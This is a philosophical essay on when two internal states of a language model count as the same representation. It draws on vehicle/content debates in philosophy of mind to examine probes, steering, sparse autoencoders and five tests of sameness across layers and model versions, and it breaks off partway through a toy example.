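# When two internal states of a language model count as the same representation: layers, token positions and model versions

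## Vehicles, contents and the residual stream

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work internally. Researchers run a language model on some text, record the numbers it computes, and look for patterns in them that match something a person can name, such as French text or a false statement. Many of their findings are about patterns that recur, such as one that appears in the middle of a network and again near its end, or one that remains after further training. Such a finding claims that two internal states are the same representation, which requires a rule for what counts as the same. Interpretability papers often leave this rule unstated. Philosophers of mind have argued over such rules for decades, mostly about brains, and their vocabulary applies to language models too.

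### Words, ink and meanings

If the word "cat" is printed once in Times and once in Helvetica, the two ink marks have different shapes, but a reader recognises the same word. The word represents a kind of animal, which is its *content*. The word itself, c-a-t in any typeface, is the *vehicle*, which carries the content. Each ink mark is a *realizer*, the physical stuff that implements the vehicle on that occasion.

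The two patches count as one vehicle because serifs make no difference to reading. Software that identifies typefaces responds mainly to serifs, so for that software the same patches would be two vehicles. We therefore can't count vehicles without knowing what processes the ink.

A second distinction, from philosophy, is between a *type*, which can recur, and a *token*, which is a single occurrence of it. The line "the cat saw the cat" has three word types and five word tokens. Language-model researchers already use "token" for a piece of text, so *token state* is a safer name for one occurrence of an internal state.

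Psychological explanation needs vehicles as well as contents, and Drayson's *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* gives the standard reason. Lois Lane has a concept of Superman and a concept of Clark Kent. Both refer to the same man, yet she treats him differently under the two names, and the content that the concepts share can't account for the difference. Philosophers have often explained the difference with what Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way a thing is presented to the thinker. Drayson objects that a naturalistic psychology can't appeal to senses, and uses vehicles instead. On this account, Lois has two vehicles with the same content, and they play different causal roles in her head.

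One vehicle can also carry two contents. The string "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. Philosophers use the example of Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like ours except that the stuff in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Oscar on Earth thinks about water and his double thinks about XYZ, and both go to the tap as a result. Arguably the two thoughts differ in content but play the same causal role, so on Drayson's account they are one vehicle with two contents.

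On this picture, two states realize the same vehicle if the system's internal processing treats them alike, though theories differ over which properties matter for that. Drayson also distinguishes realizers from token states. A realizer is whatever fills a certain causal role, while a token state only has to belong to some kind, which may be defined by content alone. We therefore learn very little from being told that two states are of the same type unless we know how they are being sorted. For example, English "cat" and French "chat" are tokens of one type if we sort by meaning and of two types if we sort by spelling.

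Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warned against inferring that thoughts with the same content have the same vehicle. A person may reason about a triangle drawn in front of her and later go through the same reasoning in imagination, but a different process may carry the thought the second time.

It is less obvious where to find vehicles in a neural network than on a printed page. Drayson mentions clusters in the space of a network's possible states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) similarly argues that vehicles can be quite abstract, and that in general they are not individual neurons or even sets of neurons.

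### What a transformer computes

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer first splits its input into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a position in the sequence. It then looks up a vector for each text token. A vector is a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers revises these vectors in turn. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to predict the next text token.

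Each revision is an addition. Write $h_l$ for the vectors that enter layer $l$, one per position. Then

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

where $f_l$ is that layer's own computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, describe two blocks inside $f_l$. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step, as their survey does.) Applying it from the bottom of the stack to the top gives

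$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l(h_l)$$

so the final state is the starting vector plus everything that any layer has added. This running total is the *residual stream*.

The term "residual stream" and this picture of it owe much to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the stream as a channel through which layers communicate. The paper notes that a vector added by one layer stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and reports hints that some neurons and attention heads do cancel earlier vectors. A pattern at layer 20 may therefore be the same vector that layer 5 added.

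They also observe that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that its individual entries have no special standing. If we rotate the axes of the stream and rotate every weight matrix that touches it to match, all the activations change but the model's behaviour stays the same. Raw activation values therefore belong to the vehicle, not the content. The processing depends on how a vector lies relative to the weights that act on it.

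GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers, so a 1,000-token prompt produces 96,000 residual-stream vectors.

### Directions, probes and dictionaries

Since single entries mean little, researchers mostly work with directions. A *direction* is a unit vector $v$ in the space of activations, and the projection $h \cdot v$ measures how far a state $h$ extends along it. The direction counts as active when the projection passes some threshold. This practice is based on the linear representation hypothesis. In the version given in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), every concept $c_i$ has its own vector $e(c_i)$, and a state that captures several concepts is the sum $\sum_i e(c_i)$.

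A *probe* is a simple classifier that finds a direction from labelled examples. To look for a truth direction, a researcher collects true and false statements, runs the model on each, and saves the vector $h$ at some layer and position, often that of the last text token. She then fits weights $w$ and $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, a number between 0 and 1, predicts the label. The model stays frozen throughout. High accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from the state but, as Zhang and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it. Sometimes the probe has learned the task by itself.

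*Steering* tests for use more directly. The researcher adds a multiple of a vector to the stream as the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, and observes how the output changes. A common way to build $v$ is to average the states from prompts that elicit a behaviour, such as flattery, and subtract the average from prompts that elicit its opposite. If the output becomes more flattering, later layers respond to something in $v$. They may also respond to other things in it, since a vector built this way can mix several concepts.

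Probes and steering both start from a property that the researcher already has in mind. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, starts from the activations. Its motivation is that networks seem to represent more properties than they have neurons, by using many nearly perpendicular directions, with the result that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. The SAE rewrites each state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, usually one with 16 to 128 times as many entries as the state has dimensions:

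$$a = \sigma(hW_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = aW_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, typically one that sets negative values to zero. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of $a$ to zero. Each dictionary entry, or *latent*, has an activation value, a direction in $W_{enc}$ that detects it, and a direction in $W_{dec}$ that it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so latent 512 at layer 10 has no built-in connection with latent 512 at layer 11.

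*Fine-tuning* continues training an existing base model on a narrower set of data, for example to make it follow instructions or refuse certain requests. Ordinary fine-tuning changes only the weights and keeps the same layers and numbered neurons. Subtracting the old weights from the new shows how much they changed, but not whether neuron 300 still has the same function.

### Two meanings of "feature"

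Researchers call most of what these tools turn up a *feature*, a word they use both for parts of a network and for what the network detects in its input. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. In a 2020 paper, Chris Olah and colleagues write that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be about parts of a network. They also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are things in the input. In a 2022 paper, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but at one point they apply it to curve detectors, which are parts of the network.

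Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, attribute confusion over the word "feature" to a failure to separate vehicle from content. Papers still use the word for both. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, dictionary elements and circuit components among the things called features, and all of these are vehicles inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) uses the word for content, the human-interpretable properties that activations encode. Zhang and colleagues use both senses in a single section, where features are what networks represent, in greater number than they have neurons, and a feature is also a row of the matrix $W_{dec}$.

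This usually does little harm because context makes the meaning clear, but it causes confusion when two representations are called "the same". If a researcher reports that the sentiment feature at layer 10 is still present at layer 20, she may mean that both states represent sentiment, or that the model's later processing treats them alike. The first can be true without the second. Lois Lane's concepts of Superman and Clark Kent represent the same man, but she reasons with them differently.

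Evidence for the first reading can also be easy to get. If the researcher trained one probe at each layer on the same labelled film reviews, both probes are about sentiment because she chose the labels. This would be true however little the two states had in common.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature more carefully, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. It adds that the structure a researcher finds may be only one of many representations of that concept. For example, a model could have two directions that each represent sentiment, and a researcher who had found one would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

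A single direction can be called a "sentiment feature" for different reasons. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), it may predict the sentiment of a text, allow steering of sentiment, or mediate the model's own decision about sentiment, and each claim needs its own test. Two states could both predict sentiment but differ in whether they mediate the model's decision.

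The ambiguity carries over to comparisons between networks. Interpretability researchers use the term *universality*, which *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes as the idea that the same features can be found across different models. If features are properties, universality means that different models detect the same aspects of the world, which would not be very surprising for models trained on similar text. If features are vehicles, universality is a much stronger claim about the models' internal structure.

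### A counting puzzle

Suppose a researcher has a direction for "this statement is true". On one prompt, it is active at 4 token positions in each of 3 layers of a base model. She runs the same prompt through a fine-tuned version and finds the direction active at the same positions and layers. How many representations has she found?

There are 24 token states (3 × 4 × 2). Counting each one as a separate representation because it is a separate occurrence is like counting five words in "the cat saw the cat". On this view, no representation can persist from one layer to the next, because an occurrence happens only once, though a similar one may follow. Counting vehicles could also give 24, but only if the processing treats the state differently at every layer and position and in each version. That claim would need evidence of 24 different causal roles.

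The answer 2 allows one vehicle per model. It assumes that layer and position make no difference to how a model processes a state. This is far from obvious, because each layer has its own weights, and if that matters, the count rises to 6. The answer also assumes that fine-tuning does make a difference, because new weights make a new system and so a new vehicle, however similar the vectors look.

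To get a count of 1, we need a standard that applies across both models. That standard could be shared content, but then we are counting contents, and Hurley's warning applies. It could also be a shared direction, or a shared history, since training turned one model into the other. All three standards give the same count here, but they can give different counts in other cases. For example, a network trained from scratch may well represent truth, but it shares no training history with the base model, and there is no reason to expect it to use the same axes.

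The description of the case is not neutral either. The singular "a direction" sounds natural only because the researcher measured all 24 vectors against one $v$. If she had trained a separate probe at each layer of each model, she would have started with 6 directions and would have had to argue for counting fewer.

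## Philosophical accounts of when two vehicles are the same

Philosophers have mostly asked when two vehicles are the same in discussing the *language of thought hypothesis*, the view that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner language, Mentalese. On this view, if Jones believes that snow is white, some neural state in Jones's head is a Mentalese sentence with that meaning. Smith shares the belief only if Smith's head contains a sentence of the same type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives a schema for sameness of type: $e$ and $e^*$ are tokens of the same Mentalese type if and only if $R(e, e^*)$. An account of when two vehicles are the same has to specify the relation $R$.

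Being similar enough does not by itself make two vehicles the same type. If $a$ is of the same type as $b$, and $b$ is of the same type as $c$, then $a$ is of the same type as $c$, but similarity doesn't carry over in this way. On a paint chart, each grey may look the same as its neighbour although the chart runs from white to black. An account based on similarity therefore also needs a rule for where one type ends and the next begins.

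### Meaning, matter and role

Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, considers three candidates for $R$. Two symbols might share a type because they have the same meaning, the same physical properties, or the same *narrow functional role*. A symbol's narrow functional role is the pattern of causes and effects that it has, or would have, within the body: which sensory stimulation produces it, which other symbols it leads to, and which bodily movements follow.

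If meaning is just reference, classifying symbols by meaning puts Lois Lane's concepts of Superman and Clark Kent under one type. Aydede objects that this also ruins generalisations about groups of people. "People who believe that Superman is nearby tend to feel safer" is plausible, but the same sentence about Clark Kent is not. If the symbols were of one type, the two sentences would be equivalent. He also imagines a community whose members fear woodchucks but not groundhogs, unaware that these are the same animal. To predict what they will do, we need types that distinguish more finely than reference does and that many people can share.

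Aydede gives physical typing much less attention. It implies that Jones and Smith share a belief because their neurons are in physically matching states, and he sets it aside as extremely unlikely. This objection is weaker for computers, since two copies of one model hold the same numbers. But even there, requiring identical raw values is too strict, as the rotated residual stream showed.

The remaining option is to type symbols by functional role, which requires deciding which causal links count. General rules of logic aren't enough, because they can take any belief to any conclusion, given a suitable "if... then" sentence. The role must also include specific links, such as the one from "x is a bachelor" to "x is unmarried". Suppose Ann also tends to infer that bachelors are neurotic, and Ben doesn't. If every link counts, their "bachelor" symbols differ in type. Since any two people differ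 in some of their inferences, hardly anyone would share a concept with anyone else. Philosophers call this problem *holism*.

The obvious remedy, counting only the links that belong to a word's definition, faces two objections. W. V. Quine denied that there is a principled line between those links and ordinary beliefs. Aydede adds that even some defenders of functional roles admit that there are too few definitional links to give each concept a role of its own. Adding widely held beliefs, such as that stars are celestial objects, would help to tell concepts apart, but anyone who didn't hold those beliefs would then lack the concept. The ancient Greeks, for example, apparently took stars to be holes in the celestial spheres, so they would have had no concept of a star.

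Aydede argues that holism is a problem for theories of vehicles as well as theories of meaning. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the language of thought, seems to have hoped otherwise. He rejected role-based theories of meaning because of holism, but appealed to differences between vehicles to explain cases like Lois Lane's. Aydede replies that defining meanings by role and sorting vehicles into types are the same project, because both sort symbols by the same causal links, and it makes no difference whether we call the result a meaning or a type of vehicle.

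Fodor avoided listing the links by proposing that two inscriptions on a machine's tape are of the same type if swapping one for the other would never change the output of any process the machine can run. We only need to know that their roles match, not what those roles are. Aydede objects to using this criterion to compare machines. Two machines can process a symbol in the same way throughout only if they have the same architecture, run the same program and perhaps hold the same background data. If we assume all that, we have already assumed most of what the criterion was supposed to establish. Fodor had conceded in 1980 that nobody had an account of when states of arbitrary computing systems are of the same kind.

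This matters for language models because some comparisons are within one model and others are between models. Two token positions at the same layer feed into the same weights, so a researcher can swap their states and see what changes. A base model and its fine-tuned version have different weights, so the researcher first has to decide which processes in one correspond to which in the other.

### Total role and primitive role

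Susan Schneider thinks that the whole language-of-thought programme has neglected this problem. In *Lot, CTM, and the elephant in the room* (2009), she argues that it has yet to provide a plausible conception of a mental symbol. Her own solution accepts holism. A symbol's type is its *total computational role*, given by all the laws of cognitive science that involve it. To turn the laws into a definition, she uses a technique named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Write the laws as one long statement $T(s_1, \dots, s_n)$ about the symbols, then replace the names with variables:

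$$\exists x_1 \dots \exists x_n \; T(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

The symbol $s_1$ is whatever fills the first place, regardless of its meaning. Schneider grants that people may not share symbols typed in this way, but replies that psychology also has laws about contents. Those laws can cover both Ann and Ben even if their symbols differ.

Gualtiero Piccinini was sympathetic but raised several doubts in *On Individuating LOT Symbols*. One was that nobody could ever discover a total role, because it covers every possible input and every internal state. Schneider replied that this is the usual difficulty with finding laws, since physicists can't be certain they have run enough tests either.

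He also doubted that her notion of a symbol had a sound basis independent of meaning, and asked how anyone would discover laws about symbols if the laws of ordinary cognitive science are stated in terms of content. Schneider answered that these laws are the algorithms that a completed cognitive science will find in the mind's general-purpose reasoning systems. She insisted on defining symbols without appeal to meaning, because a theory that explains meaning as a relation between symbols and the world can't use meaning to say what the symbols are. This also lets Oscar and his Twin Earth double have the same symbols with different meanings.

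Piccinini's remaining complaint was that replacing names with variables is a formal technique, whereas scientists identify the parts of a system by working out its mechanism. Schneider replied that sorting things by their causal role is common in science and routine in programming. She knew of no functional analysis in cognitive science, outside computer science, that included a way to individuate the states being processed.

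His alternative is *primitive computational role*, the way a symbol affects the machine's basic components and their operations. For example, the total role of the number 7 in a computer's memory depends on every program that might use it, while its primitive role is only how the circuits for adding, comparing and copying respond to its pattern of bits. Piccinini sees no need to include total role in the definition, because it follows from primitive role together with the inputs and internal states. This would also deal with holism, since Ann and Ben could have the same symbol for bachelors as long as they have the same basic architecture, whatever else they believe. Schneider asked what the primitive operations of a brain would be, and said she had found no clear answer in the neuroscience.

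We know that a transformer processes vectors using multiplication by weight matrices, attention, and a few nonlinear functions. It is much less clear when two transformers have the same basic architecture. A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same arrangement of layers, but we can predict almost nothing about how a model will process a given vector from the arrangement alone, because that depends on the weights. If we include the weights in the architecture, a single step of further training produces a new architecture, so no vehicle in the new model counts as the same as one in the old model. Piccinini's proposal works well for a conventional computer because the circuits stay fixed while the data vary, but in a neural network the weights both process the input and store what the network has learned.

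### Why meaning can't pick out the vehicles

Rupert (1998), in *On the relationship between naturalistic semantics and individuation criteria for terms*, directly states Schneider's general reason for excluding meaning. A naturalistic theory of content has to explain what makes a given representation $m$ refer to, say, cats. Identifying $m$ as "the representation that refers to cats" would beg the question, so the theorist needs some other way to pick it out. Rupert uses dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time. He argues that a representation described in these terms emerges from causal interactions between a subject and her environment, which supports theories that assign reference by causal history.

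The two probes trained on film reviews raise the same risk of circular reasoning. A researcher who calls their directions one vehicle because both track sentiment can't then claim to have discovered that one vehicle carries sentiment at both layers.

### Clusters in a layer's activation space

Nicholas Shea took the order of work that Rupert recommends and applied it to neural networks, asking what the vehicles are before asking what they represent. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), and later in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007), he defended an answer for networks that classify their inputs. He lists four things that a good way of typing vehicles should do:

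1. It should abstract away from particular weights and patterns of activation.
2. It should capture some underlying property of the network that could be the mechanism by which it performs its task.
3. It should carry over to other networks trained on the same problem.
4. It should help to explain why a network can classify new samples correctly.

Shea mainly argues against the assumption that the basic vehicles are the activations of single units. On that assumption, adding or removing one unit changes the content of every pattern in the layer. The contents also tend to be long disjunctions, because a unit often responds to samples with little in common.

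Shea's alternative is to treat clusters of points in activation space as the vehicles. A hidden layer with $n$ units has an $n$-dimensional activation space, and each sample produces one point in it. If we run a trained network on its training samples again and plot the points for those it gets right, they often form clusters. One of his examples is NETtalk, a 1987 network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to convert written text into phonemes. Its outputs were individual phonemes, but its hidden-layer activations for vowels lay apart from those for consonants.

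Why should closeness matter? Shea's argument is that nearby points are similar inputs to the same next step. If $W$ is the weight matrix that leads out of the layer, then for any two states $h_1$ and $h_2$

$$\lVert Wh_1 - Wh_2 \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert$$

where $\lVert W \rVert$ is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector. Unless $W$ stretches a great deal, points that start close together stay close together. Shea adds that closeness is the only thing that ensures similar treatment whatever the weights happen to be.

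This is a good reason to group nearby states, but a weaker reason to separate distant ones. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie far apart along a direction that $W$ maps to zero, then $Wh_1 = Wh_2$, and both states have the same effect on the rest of the network. Shea accepts that networks must bring distant points together to classify scattered inputs. Two clusters could therefore have exactly the same effect on all later processing. If states with the same effect on later processing realize the same vehicle, those two clusters are one vehicle, and counting clusters in the hidden layer gives too many vehicles.

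Shea has a separate argument that clusters are representations, based on how they explain a network's correct answers on new samples. A new sample produces an input pattern that the network has never encountered, and its hidden activations may not exactly match any earlier ones, but researchers find that new samples often fall into existing clusters. Described in terms of clusters, the network therefore processes the new sample as it did some of the old ones. It would be a remarkable accident if this kept producing correct answers, unless the new samples shared some relevant property with the old. Shea concludes that the cluster represents that property. The cluster can also misrepresent a sample that falls into it without having the property.

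Shea illustrates the point with a network that learned to tell photographs containing camouflaged tanks from photographs without them. It failed on a new batch, supposedly because all the original tank pictures had been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon. The researchers never published the result, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence. We explain the failure by saying that the network had picked up on the light, and he thinks we should explain success the same way, by naming the property the network picked up on.

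Shea acknowledges that the argument applies only where clusters form and new samples fall into them. It shows that clusters help explain generalisation, but it doesn't rule out another grouping that would do so equally well. For the requirement that vehicles carry over between networks, he appeals to Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell's comparison of separately trained colour classifiers.

The proposal has two versions. On the *modest* version, the basic vehicles are the vectors at the centres of the clusters, and every other pattern of activation is a combination of these. Two slightly different patterns are still different vehicles, even though they are built from the same basic ones. On the *radical* version, all the patterns in a cluster count as one vehicle. Shea compares this to a digital computer, in which, for example, any voltage from 0 to 1.4 volts counts as a 0 and anything higher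 counts as a 1.

He admits that the comparison is inexact, because later layers may respond to a state's position within its cluster. In that case the radical version needs a second, finer level of vehicles to capture those differences. Whether two states are the same vehicle then depends on the level.

### Directions in superposition

Shea's networks assign each input to one class, but a language model's residual stream has to encode many properties of a text at once, such as its language, its tone and whether its last claim is true. Models seem to do this by using more directions than they have dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. A state is then roughly a sum $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is how strongly the direction $v_i$ is active.

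Clusters of whole states are poor candidates for vehicles when one state can represent many independent properties. Just 20 properties that can each be present or absent independently give $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. If each combination formed its own cluster, the property "true" would be spread across about half a million clusters, so no single cluster would be the vehicle for truth.

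A natural repair is to group states along one direction at a time. States with a high projection onto $v$ form one group and states with a low projection form another, wherever they lie otherwise. But two states can have the same projection onto the truth direction and still be very far apart, because one comes from a French poem and the other from a tax form. We can then no longer argue from closeness that later layers will treat them similarly.

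Something weaker does hold. Suppose a neuron in the next layer reads the stream with weights $w$. Its input is

$$w \cdot h = \sum_i a_i \,(w \cdot v_i)$$

so the truth direction contributes $a_i (w \cdot v_i)$ to the neuron's input whatever else is active. The neuron's *output* is another matter. It depends nonlinearly on the total, so the same contribution may switch the neuron on in the poem and make no difference in the tax form. The rescaling step before each layer also divides by the overall size of the state, which makes even the contribution depend on the rest of the vector. The same direction, active to the same degree, therefore gives the next layer much the same push but can have different effects.

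The argument from generalisation is stronger. If a model handles new true statements correctly, and its states for them fall on the same side of the truth direction as its states for the old ones, we can explain its success in the same way that Shea does for clusters. As with any probe, we would still need evidence that the model uses the direction.

The more modest version is easier to defend. It treats every state as a combination of a few basic vectors, which is close to the picture behind sparse autoencoders. An important difference arises when there are more directions than dimensions. The same state can then be written as a sum in more than one way, so the vector alone doesn't determine which vehicles are present. Researchers train the sparse autoencoder to use sums with few terms, which may or may not match how the model uses the state.

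Shea notes that clusters are dispensable in purely linear networks, because a change of axes can replace every distributed pattern with the activity of a single unit. Superposition also prevents this replacement, because the network represents more than $n$ features in a space with only $n$ axes.

The radical version is harder to defend because it would count every state beyond some threshold along $v$ as one vehicle. How far a state extends along $v$ often affects later processing, as steering with larger and larger multiples of a vector shows. Shea's caveat about differences within a cluster would therefore apply to almost every case.

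Transformers may also have vehicles other than directions. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that they have several kinds. An attention head compares the vectors at different positions, so on his view the distances between activations can carry content too. He adds that a relation between vectors represents something only if some operation exploits it, and attention does exploit these relations. If he is right, a researcher could match every direction in two states and still miss a vehicle that lies in how each state relates to its neighbours.

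### Mace's vehicle indeterminacy problem

Even where philosophers agree on what vehicles should do, Caitlin Mace argues in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* (2025) that neuroscientists can't yet identify them in a way that shows they are real. She criticizes a popular position that combines realism about vehicles with a looser attitude to what they represent.

Scientists usually accept that something is real when they can detect it repeatedly, with different instruments and in different settings. For vehicles, this means finding the same pattern of neural activity at another time or in another brain. Calling two patterns the same requires a measure of similarity, and Mace argues that nobody has a principled one. For example, researchers can genetically modify an animal so that its active neurons produce a green glowing protein. If a similar group of neurons glows the next day, whether it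 is the same vehicle depends on whether we identify the vehicle by the arrangement of the active cells, their connections or where they send their signals. Requiring an exact match of cells and connections would not work, because connections differ between brains and change within a single brain from moment to moment.

She considers several ways to avoid the problem. A better instrument won't help by itself, because we could only confirm that it detects real vehicles by comparing its results with those of instruments we already trust. That comparison again requires us to say when two patterns match. Showing that a pattern has effects is more promising, but current brain interventions change many things at once, so experimenters can't be sure which change produced the effect.

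In practice, neuroscientists use *coarse-graining*, which means ignoring or averaging out some of the variation. They smooth the record of a neuron's firing, average over a group of animals, or look for activity in the same general area. Mace adapts Shea's four requirements to describe what good coarse-graining should achieve. She thinks the practice is reasonable but doesn't support realism. Shea's demand for abstraction may remove details that the brain uses, or lump several vehicles together. Patterns can also match because researchers have removed the differences between them.

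In a later piece, *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* (2026), Mace divides the problem in two, using research on *engrams*, the changes in the brain that store memories. One part, *vehicle indefinity*, is not knowing which properties mark the boundaries of a vehicle. For example, if we add three neurons to our description of a group that stores a memory, we may not know whether we have described the same vehicle more accurately or a different one. The boundaries researchers draw often depend on what their instruments can distinguish. Some techniques for labelling synapses, for instance, show that a synapse was active during remembering but not whether its activity rose or fell.

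*Vehicle disjunctivism* is not knowing which of several candidates is the vehicle. The engram, for example, might be a group of neurons, a set of synapses or something molecular. Coarse-graining, such as defining a group by the percentage of active neurons in a region, can avoid indefinity but doesn't resolve disjunctivism, because the details it discards include the synapses and molecules that are the other candidates.

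Both problems concern what we know, and Mace doesn't claim that there is no fact of the matter. But she argues that the usual solution, comparing results across methods, fails here because it relies on re-identifying vehicles. She recommends *pragmatism* about vehicles, the view that researchers are justified in talking about vehicles because doing so is useful, and that we needn't suppose such talk describes the brain's own divisions.

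### Realist replies and exact access

Frances Egan, one of the realists Mace has in mind, holds that vehicles are real physical structures, while their contents are a gloss that theorists add for their own purposes. Mace and Roskies call this combination unstable in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. They point out that an experimenter finds a vehicle by looking for activity that correlates with something it might represent, such as a feature of a stimulus, and then revising her idea of the vehicle and its content together. They see no good reason to treat content as optional if it is so deeply involved in finding vehicles.

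Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that the feature of the stimulus is an objective fact that helps determine content, not a content itself, and that its causal relation to the neural activity belongs in the theory. A provisional guess about content may help someone find a structure without being an essential property of it.

A researcher training a probe to find a truth direction needs statements labelled "true" and "false", but the resulting direction is a list of numbers. Someone who had never seen the labels could add those numbers to a model's activations and record the results. To this extent Egan is right. Mace and Roskies have a stronger case about boundaries. If two probes trained on slightly different sets of statements find slightly different directions, the researcher's view of what the vehicle represents will probably influence which one she keeps.

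A realist can also try to answer disjunctivism with better causal evidence. Najenson's *Engrams and causal specificity* (2025) proposes using measures from information theory to identify engrams by how specifically they produce particular memories and behaviours. A candidate would do well if knowing its state greatly reduced our uncertainty about which memory the subject retrieves. This gives realists a principled way to compare candidates, but they still need interventions that change one candidate without changing its rivals. Mace doubts that such interventions are possible in the brain, because nobody can hold everything else in it constant.

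In a language model, a researcher can record every activation on a prompt, run the prompt again, and change one direction at one layer and position. Everything computed before that point stays the same, and every later difference results from her change. This makes two of Mace's worries much weaker for language models. The record is complete, so no boundary has to depend on the resolution of an instrument. And when an intervention has an effect, no hidden second change could have caused it.

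Mace's other worries remain. Exact access doesn't settle whether to look for neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary or relations between positions, and several of these may pass the same causal test. A direction at layer 10 and the neurons at layer 11 that respond to it could both be necessary for some behaviour. It may be better to call them successive stages of one process than rival candidates. In a discussion below her 2026 piece, Mace agrees that her concerns could be restated as problems in identifying causal structure "without too much loss". This is a considerable concession, because a realist like Egan wanted to be realist about causal structure.

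Fodor's test still requires a similarity measure. If we applied it strictly, two states of a language model would rarely count as the same, because almost any change to an activation alters the output probabilities at least slightly. To get a useful answer, we have to decide how large a difference to ignore. This is coarse-graining again, but applied to effects on the output, where we can at least say why a difference of a given size matters.

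A pragmatist will say that the size of the tolerance depends on what the researcher wants to explain. The best realist answer is that a system sometimes sets its own tolerance. In Shea's example, the 1.4 volts stands for the point at which the computer's transistors switch, so it isn't a convention. Some language models have neurons with a similar cut-off, below which they output zero. But each neuron adds up the contributions of many directions before applying the cut-off, so the amount of any one direction needed to switch it on changes from one text to the next.

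## Five tests of sameness and how they come apart

Interpretability researchers seldom name a philosophical account of vehicles, but they rely on one whenever they compare two internal states, because any measure of similarity counts some differences and ignores others. Five kinds of comparison are common, and they can lead to different conclusions about whether two states are the same, even when every number is exact.

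### The tests

Suppose a researcher has a direction $u$ at one place, such as layer 10, and a direction $v$ at another, such as layer 20 or the same layer of a different model. The quickest comparison is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine between two state vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The *same-direction test* counts the states as one vehicle if the cosine is close to 1. This is a loose form of Aydede's physical typing, since it uses only the numbers that make up each state. Shea's argument about clusters supports the test, because the next step of processing tends to treat nearby states alike.

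The *same-firing test* ignores where the vectors point and looks at when they are active. The researcher runs the same texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at both places, records the projections $a_i$ onto $u$ and $b_i$ onto $v$, and computes their correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

If $r$ is near 1, the two rise and fall together. This test covers a symbol's causes but not its effects, which is half of what Aydede calls narrow functional role. The value of $r$ also depends on the texts. In a collection of novels, a direction for opening quotation marks might be almost indistinguishable from one for "somebody is about to speak", but a collection of academic papers would separate them.

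The *same-effect test* covers the other half. The researcher adds $\alpha u$ at one place, adds $\alpha v$ at the other in a separate run, and compares what happens to the output. If $z(x)$ is the model's list of scores for the next text token, the effect of $u$ is

$$\Delta_u(x) = z(x \mid h \leftarrow h + \alpha u) - z(x)$$

and the two vehicles are the same if $\Delta_u(x) \approx \Delta_v(x)$ across texts. She can also swap one state for the other and look for any change. This is a practical version of Fodor's swapping criterion, except that a researcher checks only a sample of texts. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team borrows from Wittgenstein to make a similar point: what a feature means is its use in the network, and that use need not be the same everywhere.

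The *same-location test* identifies a vehicle by its place in the model, so it requires no measurement. Neuron 300 in layer 12 counts as the same vehicle every time it is active, just as a neuroscientist might identify an engram with particular cells.

The *descent test* applies to versions of a model during training. The researcher saves the weights at intervals, matches each vehicle with its successor in the next saved version, and follows the chain. None of Aydede's three candidates depends on a vehicle's history in this way. The test is closer to how we recognise a person in a series of photographs that starts in childhood, where each photograph looks like the next even though the child may look nothing like the adult.

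### Same value, new direction

Take a residual stream with only two dimensions, and let $x$ be a number that is high for true statements and low for false ones. The state entering a layer is $(x, 0)$. The layer uses the value in the first entry to write an update, which copies $x$ into the second entry and clears the first:

$$(x,0) + x(0,1) - x(1,0) = (0,x)$$

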